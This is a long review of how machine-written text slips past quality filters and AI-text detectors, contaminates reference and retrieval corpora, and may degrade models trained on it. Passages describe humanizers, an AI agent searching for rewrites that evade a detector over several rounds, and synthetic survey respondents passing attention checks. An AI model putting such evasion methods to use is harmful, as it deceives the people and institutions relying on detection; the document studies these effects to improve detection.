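The classifiers that builders use to select high-quality pages are much like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project for comparing ways to build training data, describes the usual method. It trained classifiers to separate a chosen set of reference text from ordinary web pages. Such a classifier then scores every page in the collection, and the builder keeps the pages that most resemble the reference text.

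The formula for the best discriminator also applies here. Suppose a phrase appears in 6% of the reference documents and 2% of the web pages, and the classifier trains on equal numbers of each. A classifier that considers only that phrase should give a page containing it a score of 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. The score depends on how typical the phrase is of the reference text, even if the phrase has nothing to do with quality.

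The text that the filter favours therefore depends on what the builder puts in the reference set. Several of the 16 filters compared in *Data Caricatures* (2025) use Wikipedia or books as their model of good writing. The best-known filter from *DataComp-LM* instead uses a mix of machine-written instructions and answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5 and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, according to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a dataset built with the same filter and a second one, whose positive examples mix synthetic text with pages that a language model had rated as educational.

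Ordinary web pages serve as the negative examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that many of these pages are good, but the classifier still learns to give them low scores. Because the positive examples are machine-written answers and the negative examples are mostly human-written pages, such a filter could easily learn to prefer chatbot style.

*Gaperon* showed how much the reference set matters. It mixed questions taken from standard AI tests into a large web collection and ranked everything with four quality filters. The *DataComp-LM* filter, whose reference set is full of questions and answers, tended to rank the test questions higher. *Gaperon*'s own filter did not rank them significantly higher.

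### Do quality filters favour machine text?

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It examines three filters that score pages for educational value. Developers build such a filter by having a large language model rate sample pages from 0 to 5, then training a much smaller model to imitate the ratings. The researchers had the language model Qwen 2.5 rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep the information and change only the presentation.

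Rewriting raised the mean score from about 1.2 to 1.5 on one filter and to 1.6 on the other two. With a pass mark of 3, about 5% to 7% of the pages that had scored 2 or lower passed after rewriting. One of the filters was also tested on 26 subject areas, and the average score rose in every one.

Part of the problem seems to come from the language model's original ratings. Three people scored each of 100 pages on the same scale, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages where rewriting changed the filter's score most, so the difference may be smaller for typical pages.

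Every rewrite was both machine-written and in Wikipedia style, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A person who rewrote the same pages in that style might get the same higher scores. The distinction matters less for the contents of a dataset, because a language model can restyle pages far more cheaply than a person.

A quality filter that slightly favors machine text can undo part of a detector's effect. In the invented example, 643,500 human pages and 43,750 machine pages remained after detection. If a quality filter then kept 10% of the human pages and 15% of the machine pages, the machine share would rise from 6.4% back up to 9.3%. Some developers also use quality scores to weight pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes giving different weights to different quality tiers. A page with an inflated score can therefore have more influence on the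 model as well as a better chance of entering the dataset.

Evasive text may benefit less from this than ordinary chatbot text. The traces of chatbot training that detectors pick up may also raise a page's score on a quality filter that uses machine-written text as its reference. A humanizer that removes them helps the page get past the detector but could lower its quality score. Poor humanizers also add nonsense and clumsy wording, which a quality filter might catch. The rewrites in Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz's experiment were not meant to evade detection, so their results don't establish how humanized pages would score.

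### Text written to rank well

A study by He and colleagues gives some evidence about simpler filters and about pages that exist to attract search traffic. Before classifying a site, they applied the quality rules from Dolma, an open training dataset. These rules reject pages with heavy repetition, too few common English words or too many bullet points, among other faults. Every site they counted therefore had at least 15 pages that passed, including the mostly machine-written sites, which made up a fifth of recent ones. This shows that plenty of machine-written text gets through, though not that the rules favour it.

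Much of this text has a commercial purpose. Of the mostly machine-written sites from Common Crawl, 80% had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service to sell, compared with 60% of the other sites. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

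Search engines don't seem to demote such pages. He and colleagues ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing in 2025, and for 44% of them at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. These sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest. A page that answers a how-to query also resembles the questions and answers in the *DataComp-LM* reference set, so the filter trained on that set may well give it a high score. This is inferred from how the filter was trained. A direct test would compare the filter's scores for search-driven pages with its scores for other pages on the same subjects.

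### Retrieval collections

Machine-generated text can affect a system's answers without entering its training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives the best matches to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. If the answer goes online and into the collection, the system may later retrieve its own output.

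Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Text May Harm Your Retrieval!*, simulated this over ten rounds. They used 200 questions from each of four standard sets and began with a collection of only human writing. In each round, the system found 100 passages for a question, removed those that a detector flagged, and gave the top five of the rest to three language models. The models then answered the question, with or without the passages, or rewrote one of the passages. Their texts joined the collection for the next round.

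The table compares four versions of the system. One had no detector, and another used an existing detector unchanged. Huang and colleagues retrained this detector for the other two, one on direct answers to questions and the other on texts that models had written from a mixture of human and machine passages.

| Detector | Human share of top 20 results, round 5 | Human share, round 10 | Correct answers, round 1 | Correct answers, round 10 |
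|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 16.3% | 64.4% | 60.4% |
| Existing detector | 63.9% | 56.4% | 62.4% | 59.5% |
| Retrained on direct answers | 89.2% | 73.7% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| Retrained on mixed sources | 97.3% | 96.7% | 64.2% | 63.4% |

Without a detector, human writing nearly disappeared from the top search results, but the share of correct answers fell by only four percentage points. After the first round of adding machine text, the top five passages contained the right answer slightly more often than before, because the new text supplied answers missing from the original collection.

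The existing detector kept more human writing in the results, but the system gave fewer correct answers with it than with no detector. Its false alarms hurt accuracy more than the contamination it was supposed to prevent. In the first round, when everything in the collection was human, the detector removed about 7% of the passages, including some that contained the answers.

Detection became harder over the rounds even though nobody trained the models to evade it. The first machine texts were clearly more predictable than human writing. In later rounds, the models worked from passages that already mixed human and machine text, and their output became less predictable, closer to human writing. Huang and colleagues also removed recognisable chatbot phrases before adding texts to the collection, as a person hiding AI use might.

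Training the detector on mixed sources largely solved the problem in this simulation. But when Huang and colleagues trained it on texts from one more round of mixing, the share of human passages it recognized fell from 99.7% to 93.8%.

The simulation is much faster and more concentrated than contamination of a real collection would be, so it is more informative about the direction of the change than about its speed. Each round added three machine texts for every test question. By round ten, the collection held 27 texts written for each question, more than enough to fill the top 20. On the real web, most new pages have nothing to do with a given question.

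### Online surveys

Organisations that invite submissions from the public face a similar problem. *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes how the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped accepting stories in 2023 because so many were machine-written. It also mentions machine-written letters to newspapers and comments to lawmakers. Researchers might otherwise use such letters and comments as a record of public opinion.

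Many online surveys pay people to take part, which gives someone a reason to automate the answers. Researchers usually include attention checks, such as a question that tells the respondent to pick a particular answer, to filter out people who click through without reading. Sean Westwood, a political scientist, reported in the journal PNAS in 2025 that a synthetic respondent built on a language model could pass nearly all such checks while answering consistently as an invented person.

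If people fail a check more often than machines do, the check raises the share of machine responses in the data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 people and 100 synthetic respondents complete a survey, and the attention checks remove 10% of the people and 1% of the synthetic respondents. The researcher keeps 810 people and 99 synthetic respondents and counts them all as people, so the synthetic share rises from 10% to 10.9%.

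## How undetected machine text corrupts the record of human writing

Like the synthetic survey respondents, machine-written web pages that evade a filter count as human. Some can end up in a reference corpus that developers use as examples of human writing to train new detectors. Those detectors then learn to treat similar machine text as human, so more of it can pass.

### What contamination does to a detector

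For a text x, let h(x) be its probability in real human writing, m(x) its probability in the developer's labelled machine text, and c(x) its probability in the machine text that has slipped into the "human" set. With clean training sets, the best detector ranks texts by the ratio h(x)/m(x), and a lower ratio means a more machine-like text. If a share e of the human set is really machine text, the ratio becomes

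(1 − e) × h(x)/m(x) + e × c(x)/m(x)

If the contaminating text is a random sample of ordinary machine text, c equals m and the last term is e. Every text's ratio shrinks by the same factor and then rises by the same amount, so the ranking and the AUROC don't change.

The scores do change, however. When the two training sets are equal in size, the detector's probability that a text is machine-made is 1/(1 + ratio). A text with a ratio of 0.01 when the human set is clean scores 99%. If 10% of the human set is machine text, the ratio rises to 0.109 and the score drops to 90%. No text can then score above 91%, so a 95% threshold flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to about 87% restores the original classifications.

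*Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) covers the more general case where the human and machine training sets each contain some text that belongs in the other. The ranking is unchanged as long as the misplaced shares of the two sets add up to less than 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) cites earlier work showing that, in theory, training for the best AUROC on such labels produces the same detector as clean labels would.

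Evasive text is different because it concentrates on styles that are rare in the labelled machine text. The table uses invented numbers for four writing styles. The last three columns give the ratio for a clean human set and for one in which 10% of the texts are machine-written.

| Style | Human | Labelled machine | Evasive | Clean ratio | 10% ordinary machine text | 10% evasive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
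| Typical human prose | 80% | 5% | 5% | 16 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Neutral prose | 18% | 25% | 15% | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Humanized prose | 1% | 10% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot prose | 1% | 60% | 0% | 0.017 | 0.115 | 0.015 |

When the human set contains no machine text, the detector can flag both chatbot and humanized prose at a false-positive rate of 2%. Adding ordinary machine text to the set doesn't change how the detector ranks the different kinds of prose. But adding evasive machine text makes it rank humanized prose as more human than neutral human prose. Any threshold that still catches humanized prose then also flags neutral human prose, and the false-positive rate rises to 20%.

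The damage is greatest where c is much larger than m. Developers can offset it by adding labelled output from the same humanizer to the machine set, which raises m for that style, but only for humanizers they know about.

Screening recent web pages with an existing detector doesn't fully solve the problem either. A reference corpus built from the pages that pass would have a much smaller e, but most of the machine text left in it could be evasive, as in the earlier example of a million pages, and so more harmful. The formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size in real detectors, which learn from limited samples and never estimate these probabilities exactly.

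Labels can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to evasion. Shill and Nandi found that 10,847 of the 32,574 records in a training set from DetectRL, a public benchmark for detectors, had the wrong label. They matched the records to the original collection and concluded that the error arose when someone divided the data into training and test sets. In one of the test sets, 336 of 1,008 records labelled human contained machine text. (Elsewhere in the paper they describe the error the other way round, as human text labelled machine.)

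Nobody had selected those texts for their ability to pass a detector, so for training this is closer to the harmless case in the formula. But the same error in a test set distorts the results. If a third of the "human" records are machine text, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 33% and an AUROC of about 0.83.

### Detectors trained on old human writing

Developers can avoid most contamination by using old text, as Masrour and colleagues did with news, e-mails, student essays and other writing from before 2022. But people's writing changes, and a detector trained on old text may misclassify unfamiliar writing as machine-made.

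*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested how serious this could become. False accusations are hard to measure on current writing because few recent texts are known to be human. The study therefore imagined that chatbots had become common just after 2010, leaving a detector's developer to rely on human text from 2010. It used sentences from abstracts on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, and had language models rewrite the abstracts to create matching machine text. Since people wrote the original abstracts from 2010 to 2020, any flag on them was a false accusation.

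| Detector | Human sentences wrongly flagged, 2010 | Human sentences wrongly flagged, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, trained on 2010 text | 14.1% | 26.6% |
| Adaptive, with no labelled human text | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Adaptive, with labelled human text from 2010 | 8.9% | 14.1% |

The fixed detector's false positives nearly doubled in ten years. A widely used method that estimates the amount of machine text in a collection from its word patterns drifted even more. It estimated that 2.3% of human-written sentences from 2010 were machine text, and 15.1% of those from 2020. The mix of fields on arXiv also changed over the decade, which may explain some of this drift.

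A developer can always get text that is certainly machine-made by running a model, but has no equally certain source of recent human text. Ren and colleagues therefore trained the adaptive detectors on known machine text and an unlabelled batch of current text by both people and models. The training alternates between two steps. The first estimates what share of the batch is machine text. The second sets aside that share, choosing the most machine-like items, and trains the detector to tell known machine text from the rest of the batch. In the simulation, also giving the detector old human text helped slightly in 2010 but made it less reliable by 2020.

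To catch evasive text, Ren and colleagues reversed the method, training an adaptive detector on known human text and an unlabelled batch. An AI agent searched for rewriting instructions that would get abstracts past a particular detector. Pangram's catch rate fell from 96% on ordinary machine text to 27% on the rewrites, while the adaptive detector caught 93.3% of them, although Pangram scored whole abstracts and the adaptive detector scored single sentences. After three rounds in which the agent attacked each newly trained detector, an ordinary detector caught 49% of the latest rewrites and the adaptive one caught 99%. Judging by the reported accuracies, both still flagged about 10% of human sentences, which is far too many to justify accusing individuals.

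Each version of the method assumes that either human writing or machine text stays the same. If human writing drifts while new humanizers appear, the known machine text may not resemble the evasive text in the batch, and the detector could learn to treat evasive text as human, as in the formula. Ren and colleagues found that the version designed for changes in human writing was worse at catching machine text. The method also needs a batch of texts with shared patterns, which a teacher with a single suspicious essay doesn't have.

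A final test applied detectors trained on text from 2020 to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. The fixed detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the adaptive detector did. The true figure is unknown, but Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive detector's, which suggests that a large and varied training set can limit the problem for now.

### How people's writing is changing

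Chatbots seem to have sped up changes in scientific vocabulary. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. Researchers publicly identified several such words as typical of chatbots in March and April 2024, and their frequency fell from April onwards. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, and "is" and "are" kept declining.

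Geng and Trotta argue that the fall began before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which another research team had given as the cause. They think authors kept using chatbots but removed the words that had become suspicious. "Significant" is too common to attract attention, and the paper that linked it to ChatGPT had 11 citations by January 2025, compared with 87 and 58 for two papers that named rarer words. Their evidence is a correlation in time, and they did not ask any authors why they had changed their wording.

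A detector may miss such changes. When Geng and Trotta ran Binoculars on the first 1,000 abstracts of each year from 2018 to 2025, the average score did not change over time. A developer who collects abstracts from 2024 as human examples would therefore include some machine text from which people had removed the most recognisable words, and Binoculars might not flag it.

People who write without AI are also changing how they write, like the ghostwriter who gave up em dashes. Hollandbeck (2026), in *Contrariwise*, reports that some now add typos deliberately to show that a person wrote the text, and Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, describes writers reconsidering their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), a study of how people accuse one another of using AI, argues that the pressure to avoid such accusations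 narrows the vocabulary people feel free to use. It also warns that a detection tool can turn one community's idea of suitable prose into a general standard for sounding human.

These accounts show that some writers change their habits, but not how many. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which some writers were told that software would scan their work for AI. They were indistinguishable from unwarned writers on every measure of behaviour and style. But both groups relied heavily on a chatbot, with average overlap scores of 0.953 for the warned group and 0.978 for the other, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who write their own prose and fear a false accusation.

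Human editing can also change a detector's score. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers before and after professional editing. For documents from 2018 to 2022, editing lowered MAGE's false-positive rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. RADAR flagged more than 86% of the documents both before and after editing, while Binoculars flagged almost none in either case. Park and colleagues applied one fixed threshold to all the detectors, so the differences between the two versions are more informative than the absolute rates.

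Editing had a smaller effect on documents from 2023 to 2025. Park and colleagues suggest that newer writing already resembles the text used to train detectors. The smaller effect is weak evidence that people's own style has changed, because some of the later writers may have used a chatbot before sending their work to the editor.

### Texts with more than one author

A lot of current writing is part human and part machine-made, but the formula for contamination treats each text as entirely one or the other. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) cites usage data showing that in nearly two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to change text they supply.

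Many scientific conferences let reviewers use a language model to polish a review but not to write its content. To see whether detectors could enforce such a rule, Saha and colleagues took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and made versions with different amounts of AI involvement. The table shows the share that two commercial detectors labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

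| How the review was written | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| By a model, from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| By a model, with general reviewing advice as well | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| By a model, expanding a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| By a person, then polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| By a person alone | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Both detectors also have a "Mixed" label. Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", while GPTZero labelled only 10.5% "Human" and most of the rest "Mixed". Neither result is clearly wrong, because a person chose what to say in these reviews and a model changed some of the words.

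The reviews expanded from a person's main points are just as hard to classify. On average, a model turned 163 words of human assessment into a 679-word review. Pangram labeled only 5.8% of these reviews "Mixed". Pangram had estimated that 21% of the reviews at a large conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated, but Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes many reviews with substantial human input.

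A polished review can contain points the reviewer didn't make. Models sometimes added them when the prompt included the paper under review or didn't tell the model to preserve the content. Reviewers who use a humanizer to avoid being flagged can also become more likely to be flagged. After Saha and colleagues ran polished reviews through the humanizer Undetectable AI, the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" rose from 3.0% to 65.6%. The share that Pangram labelled "AI" rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

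In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to judge separately whether a person or a model had the ideas in a text and whether a person or a model wrote the prose. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the prose at least 96% of the time for three of the four combinations, but only 81% of the time when a model had written or polished a person's ideas.

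Part of that gap comes from differing definitions of AI-written text. Desai and colleagues counted prose as AI-written if a model had edited it at all, and in the lightest edits from one benchmark, a model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels text as AI only when the editing passes a certain level. Desai and colleagues left these texts out of Pangram's results because the two standards conflict on them so often. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) likewise found that detectors often flag human text after very light polishing, and warned that this can inflate estimates of AI use.

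A reference corpus has no definite contamination rate until its builder decides how to count mixed texts. Suppose it contains 600 reviews that people wrote unaided, 300 that people wrote and a model polished, and 100 that a model wrote. The contamination rate e is 10% if the polished reviews count as human and 40% if they don't. A detector trained under one rule will appear to make many errors when tested under the other.

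### Archives from before chatbots

Researchers who need text that is almost certainly human still turn to old archives. *A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) argues that a social media post from before the release of GPT-2 in 2019 is very unlikely to be machine-written. Such posts can therefore be used to measure how often detectors falsely accuse different groups of writers. Among Reddit comments dated 2019, the detector RADAR flagged 73% on r/BlackPeopleTwitter and 40% on r/Republicans. Another detector, Binoculars, flagged 21% and 15%.

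Old posts can also improve a detector. Dutta and colleagues tried this with RAIDAR, which has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes. They collected the old human posts that RAIDAR most confidently classified as machine-made, added them to its training data as human examples, and repeated the process. On YouTube comments from 2019, the false positive rate fell from 14.8% to 9.3% for Fox News videos, from 13.9% to 11.0% for CNN videos and from 16.9% to 15.3% for MSNBC videos. Only the drop for Fox News is clearly larger than the margin of error.

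Text dated before 2022 can still include machine writing. Desai and colleagues had to exclude machine-translated spam and old web text with AI-written summaries attached. Many scientific papers from those years also contain tortured phrases. The date printed on a page can also be false or outdated, so the date an archive copied the page is better evidence.

If all known human text is old, a detector may also learn to treat age as a sign of human authorship. Desai and colleagues asked models to explain their verdicts, and 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts cited a date as evidence that the text predated chatbots. On texts that combined human ideas with AI prose, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when its explanation used this argument. But the dates rarely decided a verdict on their own. Changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered at most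 four verdicts of any kind for each of three leading models, no more than repeating the same test did.

Old archives can't show how well a detector works on current human writing, and the usual substitute, labeling recent text with another detector, is circular. Desai and colleagues tested models on 1,000 recent news articles whose authorship they could not verify, using Pangram's verdicts as a guide. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labeled human, compared with one of 9,687 trusted human documents. The flagged news articles may be false positives, or they may be machine-written articles that Pangram missed. If the detector that supplies the labels misses a humanized article, a better detector that catches it will appear to have made an error.

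### Signed provenance

A publisher or author could instead attach a cryptographic signature when a text first appears. Anyone could check that the holder of a particular key had approved those exact words. With a trusted timestamp, the signature would also show that the text existed by a certain date.

The best-known standard of this kind is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and Google. It attaches a signed record of a file's origin and later edits, and some cameras and phones already use it for photographs. Text is harder to handle because people copy and paste it, and the pasted text normally loses any record attached to the original file.

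Signed writing does not yet seem to be a practical source of human examples for detectors. Ren and colleagues, who discussed the problem with prominent companies in the field, knew of no solution except paying people to write. Developers would still have to make sure the writers didn't use a chatbot, and writing done for pay may differ from what people write for other reasons.

The law helps little with this. The EU's marking rule applies to the output of AI systems and doesn't require people to certify their own writing. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of widely used AI systems to mark generated images, video and audio, but not text.

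A signature also can't show who composed the words. Wired could have signed the Margaux Blanchard feature in good faith, and the signature would have been valid. A signed history of drafts and edits would be better evidence of human work, although an AI agent can also type and revise a draft.

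## What happens to models trained on the surviving text

Mislabelled or damaged text does not necessarily make a model trained on it worse. Researchers have mostly tested for this harm by training a model on ordinary generated data and measuring how well it handles real data.

### Image classifiers trained on generated pictures

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) ran an early test of this kind in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They replaced every training photograph in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, with a generated image from the same category. They then trained an ordinary classifier on the generated images and tested it on real photographs. One of the generators was BigGAN-deep, a leading generative adversarial network at the time. If its images had followed the same distribution as the photographs, the classifier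 would have been about as accurate as one trained on photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Inception Score of the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.1% | 332 |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 54.8% | 43 |
| BigGAN-deep, best setting | 42.7% | 109 |
| BigGAN-deep, least varied setting | 5.1% | 339 |

A classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images was 30 percentage points less accurate than one trained on real images, and it recognised no real hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. VQ-VAE-2, a generator that learns without a discriminator, produced better training data even though its Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, was much lower.

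BigGAN-deep starts each image from random numbers, and keeping those numbers close to zero gives cleaner but less varied images. With the numbers kept closest to zero, the images got the best Inception Score in the comparison, better even than real photographs, but were the worst data for training a classifier.

The results changed when Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real photographs instead of replacing the photographs with them. Some of the least varied BigGAN-deep images raised accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points on a more lenient measure, while images from the other generators lowered it. Clean images with little variety do less harm when the real photographs still provide that variety.

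Later generators at first closed much of the gap. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) made copies of ImageNet with Stable Diffusion, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. They reported that classifiers trained on the copies came much closer to those trained on photographs. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) found that generated images alone were still worse than photographs, but that adding them to the photographs improved every classifier tested.

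Newer generators have made worse training data, even though their pictures look better. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser et al., 2026) compared 13 image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories, prompted with only the category's name. A classifier trained on real photographs of these categories reached 73.0% accuracy. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) instead gave 45.5%, and training on images from Qwen-Image (2025) gave 9.9%.

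A classifier trained on photographs could name the categories of the individual pictures fairly well, but the collections were too narrow. Given only a category name, the newer models kept producing similar attractive pictures. Prompting with detailed descriptions of real photographs recovered part of the loss, but someone who needs synthetic data often has no real photographs to describe. The descriptions also did little to improve fine texture, which the newer models rendered poorly.

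*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes a test in which four current image generators recreated photographs of big cats and bears from written descriptions. Many of the results looked photorealistic, but a neural network could easily tell them from the originals.

### How repeated training loses variety

All these classifiers learned from one generation of synthetic data. Model collapse is the degradation that can occur when each model trains on the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

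A bell curve shows how variety can disappear. If we draw 100 numbers from a curve with a variance of 1, fit a new curve to them, and repeat the process with each new curve, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. This happens because the usual fit sets the variance to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The sample lies slightly closer to that mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance averages only 99% of the variance of the curve that produced the numbers.

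Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average, but variety still disappears. Suppose a quantity rises or falls by 10% in each round with equal probability. Its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall together multiply it by 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99. Over many rounds almost every run shrinks, while a few runs that grow very large keep the average up. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance of the corrected bell curve likewise falls to zero with probability 1. A developer can normally afford only one run, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) and *Context Collapse* (2026) both argue that this kind of result is more informative than an average over many runs.

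Rare cases disappear first. A fact that appears in one document in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, the output of a model that learned only from that sample and reproduced it exactly would never include the fact, and neither would the output of any successor trained only on that model's text.

Language models train on far more than 100 examples. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance of the bell curve would fall by only a millionth each time. But sampling is just one of three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues describe. A model may also be unable to represent the true distribution, or its training may not find the best fit, and more data doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

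Researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue passages from those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. Later models predicted real text less well. Their output became concentrated on passages to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but it also included some that the first model would almost never have produced. When each generation's training data kept 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

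### Replacing data or adding to it

In the harsher version of this experiment, every generation discarded the human text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that data on the web accumulates, so new machine text adds to older text rather than replacing it. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates the data for the next model.

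Let σ² be the variance of the noise, d the number of coefficients the model has to estimate, and T the number of data points each generation adds. If each generation's data replaces the last, the expected error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

If the data accumulates, the factor n is replaced by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When generation i's data is added, it makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the fit 1/i as much, and the squared error it adds is scaled by 1/i². The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the middle column, each generation trains only on synthetic data from its predecessor, but the amount grows to match the accumulated total.

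| Generation | Data replaced | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A larger dataset slows the growth of the error, but keeping the original data stops the error from growing without limit, even when that data makes up only 1% of the total.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. Replacing the data made each generation worse at predicting the original stories, while accumulating it left performance the same or slightly better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models preserve their starting data, not whether they preserve human writing. In a test with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost rarer details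 such as glasses.

The proof also assumes that each generation's errors are random, so that they partly cancel. If every generation instead shifts its data in the same direction by an amount b, the same averaging moves the model's estimate by b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That is 1.9b after 10 generations and 4.2b after 100, and it has no upper limit. Evasive text could cause such a shift, because people who edit text to satisfy the same detectors push it in similar directions. If half of each new batch were fresh human writing, the shift could never exceed b.

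### The dispute over definitions

Some of the disagreement about collapse is over what the word means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under one, any increase in error caused by synthetic data counts as collapse. Another requires the error to grow without limit. Others concern the loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases or the appearance of outputs with no counterpart in the real data.

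The same result can therefore count as collapse for one team and not for another. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it described the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Shumailov and colleagues' theorem also combines two different effects. It states that the fitted bell curve ends up, on average, arbitrarily far from the original, and that its variance falls to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the growing distance comes from the curve's mean, which wanders a little further in each generation, and is unrelated to the loss of variance.

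Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of all earlier data, but they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Schaeffer also helped lead the study of accumulating data, so the two papers are not independent assessments. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a compatible result for groups of models that learn from one another. A model can remain stable even when it trains only on synthetic data if its sources are stable, but it collapses if unstable sources contaminate its data.

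For text that evades detectors, the most relevant definition of model collapse is the loss of rare cases. A model trained on this text could keep a low average error while losing the unusual facts and ways of writing that a detector tended to reject.

### Ten generations of GPT-2 and SmolLM2

The way a model picks its words also affects how badly its successors degrade. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared six ways of picking words over ten generations of two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They gave each model the first half of passages from Wikipedia and trained its successor on the continuations it wrote. After the first generation, the training data included no human-written continuations.

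At the start, perplexity on real Wikipedia text was about 29.3 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2. The table gives perplexity after ten generations and a diversity score for the text the last models wrote. This score falls when a text repeats word sequences, and human text scores 88.8.

| How the model picked words | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
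| Always the most likely word | 82.7 | 0.7 | 90.2 | 3.0 |
| Beam search (most likely of several sequences) | 78.1 | 10.9 | 88.9 | 2.9 |
| Temperature of 0.9 | 44.6 | 25.1 | 23.7 | 24.4 |
| Only the 50 most likely words | 48.4 | 70.2 | 19.0 | 57.4 |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 49.0 | 86.7 | 21.8 | 47.4 |
| Any word, by its full probability | 58.6 | 99.8 | 14.8 | 91.6 |

Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which was nearly the worst choice for both models. SmolLM2 barely degraded when text was sampled from the model's full probabilities, even though it trained on no human continuations. Sampling at a temperature of 0.9, just below the neutral 1.0, made the text far more repetitive after ten generations.

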